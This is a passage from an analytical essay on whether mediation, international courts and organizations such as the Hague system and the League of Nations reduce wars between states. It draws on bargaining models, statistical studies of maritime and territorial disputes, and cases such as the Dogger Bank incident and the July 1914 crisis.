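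The evidence loosely fits the theory. Fey and Ramsay cite a 2008 study by Burcu Savun in which the predicted chance of successful mediation rose from 1.4 per cent for mediators with no independent information to 39.7 per cent for the best informed. Savun measured information by embassies, trade and alliances, which may also give a mediator leverage, so information may not explain the whole increase. In Fey and Ramsay's own analysis of 688 disputes, the estimated effect of go-betweens who arrived before any fact-finding was positive but not statistically significant, and it was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. They add that go-betweens can also help governments that have no embassies in each other's capitals, or that need cover at home for talking to an enemy, as Israel did before the Oslo Accords.

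Mediators can do more when the secret is a state's strength, which affects what both sides can expect from a war. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who receives a private report from each state. If both claim to be strong, the mediator sometimes walks out and lets them fight, which discourages weak states from exaggerating. If only one claims to be strong, the mediator sometimes proposes a split that favors it and sometimes an equal one. A strong state that receives an equal offer therefore cannot tell whether its opponent is weak, and it accepts.

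A mediator can make war substantially less likely. Suppose that half of all states are strong, that a strong state beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and that war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over. With these illustrative numbers, the model gives a 14 per cent chance of war with the best mediator and 21 per cent with direct talks in which both sides are honest. An arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement would also leave a 14 per cent chance, so a body that relies on consent can sometimes prevent war as well as one that can enforce its decisions. This result depends on confidentiality and on a mediator who will walk out if necessary, which is a lot to ask of someone whose job is to prevent wars. Hörner and colleagues also take each state's strength as given, though a state that expects strength to win it better terms has some reason to arm before the talks.

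A mediator and an arbitrator are not equally effective against the safe first strike, because the problem there isn't secrecy. Information can calm a mistaken fear of attack, but it can't remove a real reward for attacking. In the example with winning chances of 0.9 and 0.1, both governments know the odds, the costs and each other's wishes, so a mediator has nothing to add. Even an honest report that the rival would prefer a lasting peace doesn't help, because the rival would like a successful surprise attack even more.

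### Leaders who do not weigh the costs

One objection is that real leaders do not calculate as the governments in these models do, and Fearon largely agrees. He says that irrationality and domestic politics are doubtless important, and that a clear account of rational war helps to show where they come in. He also gives some evidence for the objection. If hidden military strength were a major cause of war, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that it is stronger than they thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which they had done so, although they often revised their view of an opponent's *willingness* to fight. He suggests that military planners may disagree mainly because war is too complicated to forecast, even for people with the same facts.

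Powell shows how a rational leader might also choose a war that is bad for the country. Suppose winning would improve a ruling faction's chance of staying in power. Peace would leave the country with more to share, but the faction might lose office and be unable to claim its part. Its domestic rivals could promise it a share if it kept the peace, but it cannot rely on them to keep their word. A border settlement does not solve this problem unless it is popular enough to keep the faction in office.

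With such leaders, some kinds of help are more valuable and others less. A pause gives anger time to fade. A judgment from The Hague lets a president blame the judges for a concession that voters would not forgive in a negotiated deal. But penalties deter only people who notice them, and a leader who enjoys the gamble may not be deterred.

Information could also help with the first-strike problem when both sides overestimate the advantage of striking first. Suppose the generals on both sides believe that A has a 0.9 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.1 chance if B does, when the true figures are 0.6 and 0.4. With costs of 0.30 each, any share for A between 0.30 and 0.70 would keep the peace, but neither government believes that any share would. An outside body with good military analysts could try to correct the error, but it would have to persuade the governments to trust its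 estimate over that of their own generals before either side acted on the mistake.

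## Do international courts and mediators reduce fighting?

Political scientists have studied this question by listing disputes between states over many decades, recording which states had accepted a court's jurisdiction or which outsider stepped in, and comparing what happened next. Some look for militarized disputes, in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses force, a category much broader than war. On 29 July 1991, for example, the US Coast Guard boarded and seized a Canadian fishing boat, the *Eliza Joye*, in waters that both countries claimed. Mitchell and Owsiak's *Judicialization of the Sea* treats the incident as a use of military force. Other researchers instead ask whether the parties reached an agreement and kept it, which doesn't show whether they would otherwise have fought.

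### Bargaining in a court's shadow

Mitchell and Owsiak's 2021 study comes closest to testing Bostrom's advice, because it examines what happens when states choose a court in advance. The study covers the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in 1982 and came into force in 1994. The convention gives a coastal state a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, and rights over fishing and drilling in an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles. Members promise to settle disputes by any peaceful means they choose. If that fails, either state can usually take the other before a court or tribunal whose decision binds both.

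Article 287 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each member declare which forums it accepts. It can choose the convention's own International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the ICJ, ordinary arbitration under Annex VII, or specialist arbitration under Annex VIII, which covers fisheries, the marine environment, research and navigation. Disputes between states that have chosen different forums, or none, go to Annex VII arbitration. Appel's *Causal Inference, International Law, and Maritime Disputes* reports that only 47 of the 164 states that had ratified the convention had made a declaration.

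A member that makes no declaration can therefore still end up before arbitrators. The main effect of a declaration is that states know who will judge the case, and Mitchell and Owsiak think this changes how they negotiate. They borrow the idea from a 1979 study of divorce by Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser, who described couples as bargaining "in the shadow of the law", taking into account what a judge would order.

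Suppose two states dispute a fishing ground worth 1, and a court case would cost each of them 0.05. If both know the court's past rulings and expect it to give A 0.60, A will accept any offer above 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can reach a deal. If neither knows who the arbitrators will be, A may expect 0.75 while B expects A to get only 0.45. A then holds out for 0.70 and B offers at most 0.50, so the dispute continues.

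A court ruling can help states that were not part of the case. After oil was discovered under the North Sea in the 1960s, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands could not agree on how to divide the seabed. A line at equal distance from each coast would have left West Germany with little, because its coastline curves inwards. The ICJ ruled in 1969 that equitable principles applied instead, and the three governments then negotiated the boundaries themselves. The ruling also gave other states with irregular coastlines a better idea of how a court would decide their disputes.

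To find out whether this happens generally, researchers need a list of the quarrels that never reached a court. Mitchell and Owsiak took their list from the Issue Correlates of War project, which records a maritime claim whenever official representatives of two governments contest the ownership or use of an area of sea. The project lists 143 such claims in the Americas and Europe between 1900 and 2001. States threatened, displayed or used force in 28 per cent of them, and the claims led to 90 militarized disputes in all.

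### More claims under one court, fewer under another

Mitchell and Owsiak compared pairs of states year by year, including only pairs that share a border, lie within 250 miles of each other by sea, or include a major power. This gave them 23,737 observations for 1970 to 2001, though the same pairs appear every year and a single claim can last for decades. They estimated how the odds of having a maritime claim varied with each kind of commitment, controlling for factors such as trade, alliances, democracy, relative power and the time since the pair's last militarized dispute.

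The table below converts the estimates in a working version of their article into odds ratios. A figure of 0.5 means the odds of a claim were half those for otherwise similar pairs without the commitment. The last column comes from a separate analysis of the years 1920 to 2001.

| The pair's commitment | Odds of a maritime claim | Militarized disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Both ratified the convention | 0.28 | Less likely |
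| Both accept ITLOS | 0.23 | None occurred |
| Both accept Annex VIII arbitration | 0.58 | No clear difference |
| Both accept the ICJ | 3.6 | More likely |
| Annex VII applies, by choice or by default | 2.8 | Less likely |
| One or both chose several forums | 1.5 | Less likely |

In the published article, Mitchell and Owsiak report as their central finding that states which file declarations have fewer maritime claims, negotiate more peacefully and need courts less. The table supports the finding of fewer claims only for ITLOS and Annex VIII. Appel, who reviewed the published article, describes it as linking declarations with *more* new maritime disputes, and Mitchell and Owsiak also write in the working version's conclusion that declaring pairs often have more claims. If both states accept both courts, the estimates for ITLOS and the ICJ nearly cancel, leaving odds of about 0.8 before accounting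 for the increase associated with choosing several forums.

Mitchell and Owsiak suggest that uncertainty explains the bad results. States that face Annex VII arbitration do not know who their judges will be, and states that have chosen several forums do not know which one will hear the case. This explanation fits the ICJ poorly, because it is a standing court with decades of rulings on maritime boundaries. Mitchell and Owsiak can only speculate that its judgments may vary more than those of ITLOS. In 2011, Mitchell and Emilia Powell had also found more militarized disputes between states that both accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. Pairs in the Americas accounted for that result, while in Europe, pairs that accepted the court had fewer disputes.

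The spotless record of ITLOS is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the convention was in force for only about seven of the years in the data. Ten pairs of states that each ran a 1 per cent risk of a militarized dispute every year would have about an even chance of all getting through seven years without one, whether or not a court existed.

The evidence on negotiation is somewhat better. Among pairs of states that already had a maritime claim, those that both accepted the ICJ, and those with several declarations, were more likely to try to settle it peacefully. Pairs with several declarations, or with Annex VIII in common, turned to direct talks, while pairs subject to Annex VII made more use of mediators and other non-binding help. No pair that shared ITLOS or either kind of arbitration took its claim to a binding forum. Mitchell and Owsiak think this is because the parties settled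 to avoid a trial. States might also leave a court unused because they don't take it seriously, so this interpretation depends on the evidence of extra negotiation.

Pairs of states in which at least one had *signed* the convention used peaceful methods more, but ratification made no clear difference. This counts against fear of a lawsuit as the main cause, because only ratification exposes a state to a case. Perhaps the agreed limits of 12 and 200 miles explain much of the effect, because they gave governments a common starting point, as a focal settlement does.

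### Which organizations get states to agree?

Hansen, Mitchell and Nemeth (2008), in *IO Mediation of Interstate Conflicts*, studied help from many kinds of outsiders, using the same project's records of 1,690 attempts to settle disputes peacefully in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East. The records cover disputes over territory from 1816 to 2001 and over seas and rivers from 1900 to 2001. International organizations took an active part in about one in ten of the attempts.

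| Who helped | Parties agreed | Agreements that the parties kept | Agreements that ended the dispute | All attempts that ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (direct talks) | 57% | 76% | 20% | 11% |
| Global organization | 54% | 89% | 50% | 27% |
| Regional organization | 58% | 86% | 34% | 20% |
| Other third party | 52% | 72% | 28% | 14% |

Organizations did not make agreement more likely. But the agreements they helped produce were more likely to last and to settle the whole dispute, so an attempt that involved a global organization was more than twice as likely to end the dispute as direct talks were. The gap in compliance is smaller, at 13 percentage points. An agreement counts as kept if both sides carried out its terms within five years or by the deadline they had set.

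Courts account for much of the success of global organizations. The ICJ and its interwar predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, produced about 19 of the 44 agreements in that row. The ICJ succeeded in 16 of 17 attempts, compared with one in 14 for the UN secretary-general. The difference is so large that it probably reflects how the cases arise and how the researchers define success. A court hears states that have consented to its jurisdiction and almost always issues a ruling, which appears to count as an agreement. A secretary-general may get the disputes that nobody else could solve, and can only make suggestions.

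Hansen and colleagues tried to find out what makes an organization effective. They graded each one from minimal, with meetings and perhaps a small secretariat, to interventionist, with procedures for settling disputes or other ways to coerce members, and the means to enforce decisions. They then combined this grade and whether the procedure was binding into a single scale. In their model, the chance of agreement rises from 57 per cent at the bottom of the scale to 81 per cent for binding procedures run by organizations of middling strength, and to 94 per cent for binding procedures run by the strongest. These figures therefore don't separate the effect of a strong organization from the effect of a binding procedure.

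They also found more success among organizations whose members had all been democracies for a long time. The predicted chance of agreement was 62 per cent if at least one member was not a democracy, and 98 per cent for the most democratic organizations in the data. NATO and the European Union were exceptions, with a combined four agreements in 14 attempts, all in European maritime disputes that were unlikely to turn violent. Some weaker organizations did much better. The boundary commission that the United States and Mexico set up in 1889 has the lowest grade for strength, but it helped produce agreements in about six of nine attempts.

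An organization's age made no difference. This is weak evidence against building a body early so that it can earn a reputation for honesty, because if that worked, older organizations should have done better. But the analysis included only about 125 attempts by organizations, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

The state that wanted to change the status quo made the larger concessions in 41 per cent of the agreements that global organizations helped to produce, compared with 12 per cent of those reached through direct talks. This may be because the law tends to favour whoever already holds the territory. The difference also gives a rising state that wants to revise a border some reason to avoid these organizations, and such a state is often the one its neighbours fear.

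### Binding rulings, sanctions and loans

According to Hansen and colleagues, Mitchell and Paul Hensel found in a 2007 study of compliance that organizations were more likely to produce successful agreements when they used arbitration or adjudication. When organizations only mediated or offered their good offices, states kept the agreements less reliably than ones they had negotiated by themselves. Mitchell and Hensel argue that binding methods succeed because a state damages its reputation by defying a ruling, the procedure brings out information, and the organization often helps carry out the terms. For example, the UN secretary-general helped Nigeria and Cameroon implement the ICJ's decision on the Bakassi peninsula, which both had claimed.

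A high rate of compliance is weaker evidence for binding procedures than it looks. States agree to be bound mostly when they can accept losing, and they are then likely to comply whether or not the procedure itself is effective. The rate therefore partly reflects how carefully governments choose their cases.

Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom measured fighting more directly in a 2004 study that Hansen and colleagues also summarize. They tested whether pairs of states had fewer militarized disputes between 1950 and 1991 if they belonged to the same organizations. Shared membership had no effect if the organization was minimal, or if it had a proper bureaucracy but could not intervene. Shared membership of interventionist organizations, which can for instance withhold loans or aid, reduced the number of new disputes. Militarized disputes were more common where the members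 of an organization had very different foreign policies.

This result fits the bargaining theory, since a threat to withhold money makes attacking less rewarding. But while losing a loan may discourage a border skirmish, the loss would be trivial compared with the gain from destroying one's main rival without retaliation.

### Clear law and new law

Law can also help states settle before anyone goes to court. In *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2011) studied territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000 to see when states sought to change a border by negotiation instead of force, when they reached a final settlement, and when they preferred a court or arbitrators to direct talks. They argue that the law provides a focal point for a settlement when it is unambiguous and clearly favours one side, and they report strong and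 consistent support for this.

This argument depends on existing law to show which side has the better claim. In territorial disputes, lawyers can often tell, because they have centuries of treaties, maps and judgments to draw on. A dispute over a weapons technology that nobody had foreseen would have no such body of law, so a court would have to make the rule as it decided the case.

New rules can also start disputes. *The Law Behind Dispute Onset* (Yüksel 2024) argues that conventions and court judgments often create periods of legal uncertainty, when several rules compete and governments disagree about how to apply them. This gives states both the opportunity and the incentive to claim more than they otherwise would. Yüksel develops the argument through disputes over maritime boundaries, although Mitchell and Owsiak found that ratifying the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was associated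 with fewer maritime claims. The lawyer Donald Rothwell calculated that the creation of 200-mile zones alone produced 400 overlapping claims, a figure cited in the *Introduction to the Symposium on Sara McLaughlin Mitchell & Andrew P. Owsiak* (2021).

Both findings may be right. A new treaty could unsettle boundaries that states had ignored, then make them easier to agree on once courts had ruled on the doubtful points. If so, this is a further reason to build these institutions early, so that the unsettled period comes when an excessive claim leads to a diplomatic protest rather than during a crisis.

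### Do courts make states peaceful, or do peaceful states join courts?

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for all these results, which is that courts handle minor matters between governments that would have stayed at peace anyway. Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in 2005 that international courts hear few cases, and at high expense. Mitchell and Owsiak set out the rest of the sceptical position, which is that powerful states prefer direct talks, or arbitration in which they have more control, and that states keep their most important disputes out of court by refusing compulsory jurisdiction or attaching exceptions to it.

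A small caseload does not by itself show that a court is ineffective, since a court that led every pair of states to settle would have no cases. Posner and Yoo accept in principle that states might settle because they can foresee the judgment. Their point about who joins is much harder to answer. It describes a selection effect, in which results are distorted because the states that use a mechanism differ from those that do not.

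This example uses invented numbers to show how large the distortion can be. There are 100 friendly pairs of states and 100 hostile ones. Over ten years, a friendly pair has a 2 per cent chance of a militarized dispute and a hostile pair has a 20 per cent chance. A court then opens.

| What the court does | Friendly pairs that join | Hostile pairs that join | Dispute rate, members | Dispute rate, outsiders |
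|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 10 | 4% | 17% |
| Halves the risk for members | 10 | 80 | 9% | 5% |

In the top row, the court has no effect, yet its members have about a quarter as many disputes as outsiders because nearly all the friendly pairs joined. In the bottom row, the court is very effective but looks harmful because the pairs that joined were mostly the ones with something to fight about. This kind of selection could explain the poor record of pairs that accept the ICJ, if states with an ongoing dispute are more eager to have a court available.

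A researcher who knew which pairs of states were friendly could compare equally friendly pairs and get the right answer in both rows. This is why these studies control for so many other factors. But researchers cannot directly observe how much governments want peace, and alliances, trade and years without a dispute are only rough signs of it.

Mitchell and Owsiak offer two replies. First, they found that states do not wait to settle their boundaries before making declarations. Depending on the type of declaration, the pair's maritime boundary was still unsettled in 59 to 78 per cent of the yearly observations in which states had made one. An unsettled boundary is not necessarily a tense one, though, so this answers only the crudest version of the objection.

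Their other reply is more persuasive. They ran a similar analysis of land disputes and found starkly different patterns. If declaring states were just more peaceful in general, they should have behaved the same way on land as at sea.

Appel answers, in effect, that a government's reasons for accepting a court may be specific to the sea. A state may have a strong legal case over its waters, or maritime disputes too complicated to settle in direct talks. Neither reason would show up in its behaviour over land. He adds that some states may declare merely to please allies or trading partners. He concludes that the declarations seem to *screen* states, revealing which already want to settle, rather than *constrain* them. Appel is hardly hostile to international law, since he co-wrote the 2011 study of territory with two others.

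Appel also points out that an average can hide large differences between governments. Some leaders need a judge to blame before they can make an unpopular concession, so the possibility of a court case doesn't help them unless the case goes ahead. A leader who is secure at home can settle quietly beforehand. He therefore thinks Mitchell and Owsiak's results apply to governments that want a peaceful outcome, face a legally complicated dispute and have little need of political cover.

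If Appel is right, Bostrom's advice is less persuasive. A new court would mostly give peaceful states another way to declare their good intentions, while states that might strike first would stay out. A court that only revealed which states were peaceful, without changing how they behaved, could still help a little, because governments would have less reason to fear neighbours they knew intended to settle disputes. But this would work only if hostile states hesitated to make the same declaration, and they would give up little by making one they could withdraw at any time.

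Hansen and colleagues addressed selection with a statistical model that first predicts when an organization gets involved and then whether the parties agree. Organizations were about three times as likely to help with the most important claims as with the least important, which should make their record look worse than it is. But the unmeasured factors that brought organizations in also seemed to make agreement more likely, which would make that record look better.

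Appel recommends methods that follow the same states over time. Suppose militarized disputes fall from 10 a year to 6 among pairs of states that accept a court, and from 10 to 7 over the same years among similar pairs that do not. A researcher would then credit the court with preventing one dispute a year instead of four, because disputes also fell by three a year among the pairs without a court. This comparison would still mislead if governments accept courts just when their relations are about to improve. Ruling that out would require assigning states to courts at random, which no government is likely to permit.

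### Rivals with the most dangerous weapons

None of the data closely resemble Bostrom's case. They include major powers, but most of the disputes counted were over fishing grounds, rivers and stretches of border. Even the law of the sea convention, the most ambitious system of advance consent, lets members exclude disputes about military activities and maritime boundaries from its binding procedures. These are the disputes most likely to involve their navies, and China relies on the exceptions in the South China Sea.

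Organizations also seem less effective at settling disputes when their most powerful members disagree. Hansen and colleagues found that attempts at settlement succeeded more often when the major powers in the organization had similar foreign policies, as measured by their alliances. Similarity among the members as a whole had no clear effect. An organization settling a dispute between two of its own major powers would usually lack that advantage.

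More data of the same kind would not help much. The five permanent members of the Security Council form ten pairs. Suppose that each pair has a 0.2 per cent chance of going to war in any year, and that a good mechanism would halve it. Over a century, there would be two such wars on average without the mechanism and one with it, but there would be a 14 per cent chance of no war even without it. A hundred years of peace between these states would therefore be weak evidence that any institution had caused it, and a single war would be weak evidence that the institutions had failed. Even after all this research, Section 1's illustrative 2 per cent chance that a working mechanism averts a catastrophic war remains a guess.

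When the United States seized the Canadian fishing boat in 1991, it also knew it would be dealing with Canada for a long time, so a damaged reputation could hurt it. A safe first strike would remove that restraint, as it would for Fearon's gunslingers.

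## Did the mechanisms built before the two world wars help?

The Hague peace conferences were a fairly close trial of Bostrom's advice. According to Global Maritime History, foreign ambassadors at a weekly meeting at the Russian foreign ministry on 24 August 1898 were surprised to learn that Tsar Nicholas II wanted an international conference on peace and the limitation of armaments. Delegates from 26 states met in The Hague in May 1899, and 44 states took part in a second conference in 1907.

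Governments founded the League of Nations and the United Nations in the aftermath of world wars, but when the Hague delegates first met, Europe had seen no general war since 1815. They also had time, since the first conference opened fifteen years before the First World War and the illustration in Section 1 allowed only ten for building a useful mechanism.

### What the Hague conferences built

The most important result of 1899 was the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, which the University of Minnesota reproduces in full. States agreed to try mediation before fighting, "as far as circumstances allow". Any outside power could offer to mediate, even after a war had begun. The quarrelling states could refuse the offer but could not treat it as unfriendly. Under Article 7, a state that accepted mediation could keep mobilizing, that is, calling up its reservists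 and moving its army to the frontier. In another procedure, similar to the use of seconds in a duel, each side could name a friendly power to negotiate for it. These talks could last up to thirty days, during which the parties themselves stopped discussing the dispute.

Two states that disagreed about facts could set up a commission of inquiry. They defined its questions and promised to give it evidence "as fully as they may think possible". The commission reported what had happened, and the states decided what, if anything, to do about it.

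The Permanent Court of Arbitration consisted of an office in The Hague and a list of possible judges, to which each state could name up to four. Two states that wanted a ruling first signed an agreement defining their dispute. Unless they agreed otherwise, each picked two arbitrators from the list, and those four chose an umpire. The award was binding, with no appeal. But the tribunal could only note a state's refusal to hand over documents, and nobody was responsible for enforcing awards.

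Of the four measures in Section 1, this system was strong only on binding outcomes, and only after both states had agreed to arbitrate. Yang and Lange, in *Peace Through Law*, describe the general duty to settle disputes peacefully as an obligation of conduct. A state that tried to settle a dispute and failed did not breach this duty.

### Why arbitration stayed voluntary

Governments already knew arbitration well. Harris (2015), in *Between Law and Diplomacy*, counts more than 1,000 agreements to arbitrate past or future disputes, made from the late eighteenth century through the First World War. At The Hague, governments argued about whether to make arbitration compulsory. In 1899 Russia proposed a short list of subjects, such as postal treaties and certain claims for money, on which a state would have to arbitrate if the other side asked. Even on these subjects, a state could have refused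 if its vital interests or honour were at stake.

Germany objected to making arbitration compulsory for a list of disputes. Its chief delegate, Count Münster, told Andrew White, the head of the American delegation, that Germany could mobilize in ten days, which neither France nor Russia could match, and that arbitration would only give its rivals time to get ready. White recorded this in his diary. The conference dropped the list, and Germany then accepted the voluntary court.

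Supporters of compulsion tried again in 1907 and won a committee vote by 32 to 9, with 3 abstentions. Military Wiki's *Hague Convention of 1907* lists the United States, Britain, Russia, France, China and Persia among those in favour, and Germany as the leader of the few that blocked the plan. Austria-Hungary voted with Germany. The conference required near-unanimity, so nine states were enough to stop the plan.

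The plan would have done little in a serious crisis anyway, because it too let states exclude disputes over vital interests and honour. The article on commissions of inquiry had the same exemption, and the 1907 text published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration retains it. Pairs of states wrote similar exemptions into their own treaties. In 1903 Britain and France promised to arbitrate legal disputes unless these affected the vital interests, independence or honour of either. Each government judged for itself what its honour required, so it could opt out when it most wanted to.

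The delegates found it easier to restrict weapons that hardly worked yet. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the 1899 conference prohibited poison gas, expanding bullets and bombs dropped from balloons. The balloon ban, *Declaration (IV,1)*, was to last five years. It applied only between states that had joined it and lapsed as soon as an outsider entered the war.

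The 1899 Hague declaration against dropping projectiles from balloons expired in September 1905. By then aircraft were improving, and the great powers had become more reluctant to renew it, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the 1907 version. That version was supposed to last until a third Hague conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force. German airships bombed Liège and Antwerp in August 1914.

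The convention on disputes held up better over time. It mentioned no weapon, so new weapons gave states no reason to drop it, and the second conference renewed and expanded it. This supports the argument in Section 1 that dispute settlement is easier to prepare in advance than a ban.

### The Dogger Bank incident

In October 1904 Russia was losing a war with Japan and sent its Baltic fleet to the Far East. Russian agents had warned the commander, Admiral Rozhdestvensky, that Japanese torpedo boats might attack him in European waters. On the evening of 21 October, one of the fleet's transport ships, which had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish vessel, then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. At about one in the morning, the admiral's division met about thirty British trawlers at the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. It fired for ten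 to twelve minutes, killing two fishermen, wounding six and sinking a boat. The Russians also hit one of their own cruisers, then sailed on without helping the fishermen.

Britain was Japan's ally, and the British public was furious. The foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, told the Russian ambassador that the two countries might be at war within a week if the Russian fleet did not call at the Spanish port of Vigo. On 27 October the Admiralty warned its commander at Gibraltar that he might have to stop the Russians by force. The Tsar had already sent his regrets, but Lansdowne wanted an international inquiry and punishment for the guilty officers. Russia's foreign minister replied that the demand for trial and punishment was humiliating to a great power.

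The Hague convention gave Britain and Russia a way to resolve the dispute. Lansdowne had cited its articles on inquiry in his demands, and on 28 October the Tsar proposed a commission of inquiry as his own idea. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* credits the suggestion to France, which had reason to press both sides because it was Russia's ally and had settled its colonial quarrels with Britain that April. Russia agreed to leave behind the officers concerned and any important witnesses, and the rest of the fleet continued its voyage.

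The two governments then went beyond the convention. A Hague inquiry was supposed to report only facts, in disputes that did not involve honour. This dispute did involve honour, and the governments asked the commission to assign responsibility and blame as well. Russia resisted the word "blame" until the two sides added a phrase about subjects of other countries, so that the word no longer applied only to Russian officers.

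Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard the evidence in Paris in early 1905. Choate (1905), in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, forwarded their report to Washington. The majority held that no torpedo boats had been nearby and that Admiral Rozhdestvensky was responsible and had no justification for opening fire. The Russian member disagreed. All five accepted that Rozhdestvensky had tried to spare any boat he recognized as a trawler, and they declared that nothing in the report discredited his military qualities or his humanity. In March Russia paid £65,000 in compensation.

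The commission deserves only part of the credit for preventing a war. The Tsar had apologized and promised compensation before the admirals were appointed, and Russia had strong reason to avoid a second enemy. Accidents are also easier to settle than most quarrels, since a state can apologize without giving up territory or setting a precedent. But the apology had not satisfied Britain, and Russia would not punish its officers on British orders. An inquiry by mostly neutral admirals gave Britain a finding of fault that Russia could accept. The two governments might have devised something similar themselves, but they would have had to do it within days, while British warships were gathering.

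Waiting also did little harm, because the four months between the shooting and the report left neither side more vulnerable to the other. In 1909 France and Germany took a comparable quarrel to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, after French soldiers in Casablanca had seized deserters from a German consular escort. So Germany was willing to use the Hague system when a quick decision mattered little.

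### The offers of July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a young Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible and delivered an ultimatum at 6 p.m. on 23 July, allowing 48 hours for a reply, as *Austrian Ultimatum to Serbia, 23 July 1914* records. Serbia conceded nearly everything. According to Milestone Documents' *Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia and the Serbian Reply*, it rejected only the demand to let Austro-Hungarian officials investigate on Serbian soil. Serbia offered to put the matter before the Hague tribunal or the great powers if Austria-Hungary was still dissatisfied.

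A commission of inquiry would have suited this dispute well. Austria and Serbia disagreed about whether Serbian officials had helped the assassins, and neutral investigators could have looked into it without Austrian police crossing the border. They might have partly vindicated Austria, because the head of Serbian military intelligence had helped to organize the plot.

On 7 July most of Austria-Hungary's ministers agreed to make demands that Serbia would have to refuse, so as to clear the way for war. When Russia asked it to extend the deadline, Austria-Hungary declined. In its official defence of the decision, in CIDOM's *Austro-Hungarian Red Book* (2015), it said that more time would have allowed Serbia to procrastinate and "opened the door to the intervention of other Powers". On 27 July the foreign minister, Count Berchtold, advised the emperor that the other powers might still attempt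 a peaceful settlement unless Austria-Hungary declared war. It did so the next day, although its army could not invade for another two weeks.

The Tsar tried next, telegraphing Kaiser Wilhelm II on 29 July that it would be right to hand the problem "to the Hague conference" (the wording in Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*). Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, told his ambassador in Russia that this was out of the question. Early on 30 July the Tsar telegraphed again, mentioning that Russia had decided five days earlier on the military measures it was now taking. He described them as a defence against Austria and hoped they would not interfere with Wilhelm's mediation. Wilhelm wrote in the margin that he could no longer mediate because the Tsar was using the talks to hold Germany back while Russia increased its head start.

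### What the timetables explain

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still moving its reservists long distances on a sparse railway network. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days. German mobilization therefore led almost directly to war, and Germany had warned Russia of this.

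To illustrate with round numbers what thirty days of mediation could have done to such a plan, suppose that Germany needs 14 days to mobilize and Russia needs 42, and that nobody fights until the talks have failed.

| During the talks | Germany ready | Russia ready | Days Germany can fight before Russia is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No talks take place) | Day 14 | Day 42 | 28 |
| Neither side mobilizes | Day 44 | Day 72 | 28 |
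| Both sides mobilize | Day 14 | Day 42 | 12 |
| Only Russia mobilizes | Day 44 | Day 42 | None |

Article 7 let both sides mobilize during mediation. With these numbers, Germany would have lost more than half of its advantage by agreeing to talk, and all of it if it alone had held back from mobilizing. Waiting would have been harmless only if both armies had stood still, and Germany could not reliably check whether Russia's had. Münster had described the same problem in 1899.

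Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that railway schedules drew governments into a general war they had not intended. Marc Trachtenberg later argued that leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg knew what mobilization meant and chose it anyway. In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (1969) quotes a 1918 conversation in which Bethmann Hollweg said that isolation and Austria's relative decline had forced Germany into "a policy of utmost risk", which suggests that he knew how dangerous the policy was when he chose it.

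The order of events also limits what the timetables can explain. Austria turned down the Serbian offer on 25 July and declared war three days later, before Russia or Germany had ordered general mobilization. It hurried because it wanted a war with Serbia and was afraid that somebody would prevent it. It was not rushing to gain from striking first, since its army was far from ready.

Military timetables explain more about the Tsar's offer, which came when Germany could still have restrained Austria. On 28 July Wilhelm read Serbia's reply and concluded that it removed every reason for war, although he wanted Austria to occupy Belgrade as a guarantee. Two days later he was calculating how far ahead Russia was in its military preparations.

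### The League's successes and failures

The League of Nations began work in 1920 with much stronger rules. Members had to take any dispute likely to cause a rupture to arbitrators, a court or the League's Council, with no exemption for disputes over national honour. They had to wait three months after the ruling or report before going to war. The other members were supposed to cut off trade with any member that broke these rules by going to war.

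The Permanent Court of International Justice added a standing bench of judges. The legal scholar Anna Spain, in *International Dispute Resolution in an Era of Globalization*, counts 29 cases and 27 advisory opinions between 1922 and 1946. One case concerned eastern Greenland, part of which Norway had occupied in 1931. The judges ruled for Denmark in 1933, and Norway gave up its claim. The ruling settled a territorial dispute, but both states had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and neither was likely to fight. Japan never accepted that jurisdiction, so China could not take Japan to court over Manchuria.

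Most of the dangerous quarrels went to the Council. On 19 October 1925 a border guard shot a Greek soldier on the frontier with Bulgaria, and Greece's military ruler, General Pangalos, sent troops several miles into Bulgarian territory. Bulgaria, whose army was limited by the peace treaty, ordered its soldiers to offer little resistance and appealed to the League. The Council's president, the French foreign minister Aristide Briand, telegraphed both governments to stop. The Greeks called off an attack on the town of Petrich hours before it was due to begin. On 26 October the Council gave the two sides 24 hours to order a withdrawal and 60 hours to complete it, and they complied. A commission of inquiry then recommended that Greece pay about £45,000 in compensation, which it did.

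On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers blew up part of a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in the Chinese region of Manchuria. They blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region. China appealed under Article 11 of the League's Covenant, which Bulgaria had also used. Decisions under that article needed a unanimous vote of the Council, including the disputing states. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 for Japan to withdraw by 16 November. Japan cast the one vote against, so the resolution had no legal force.

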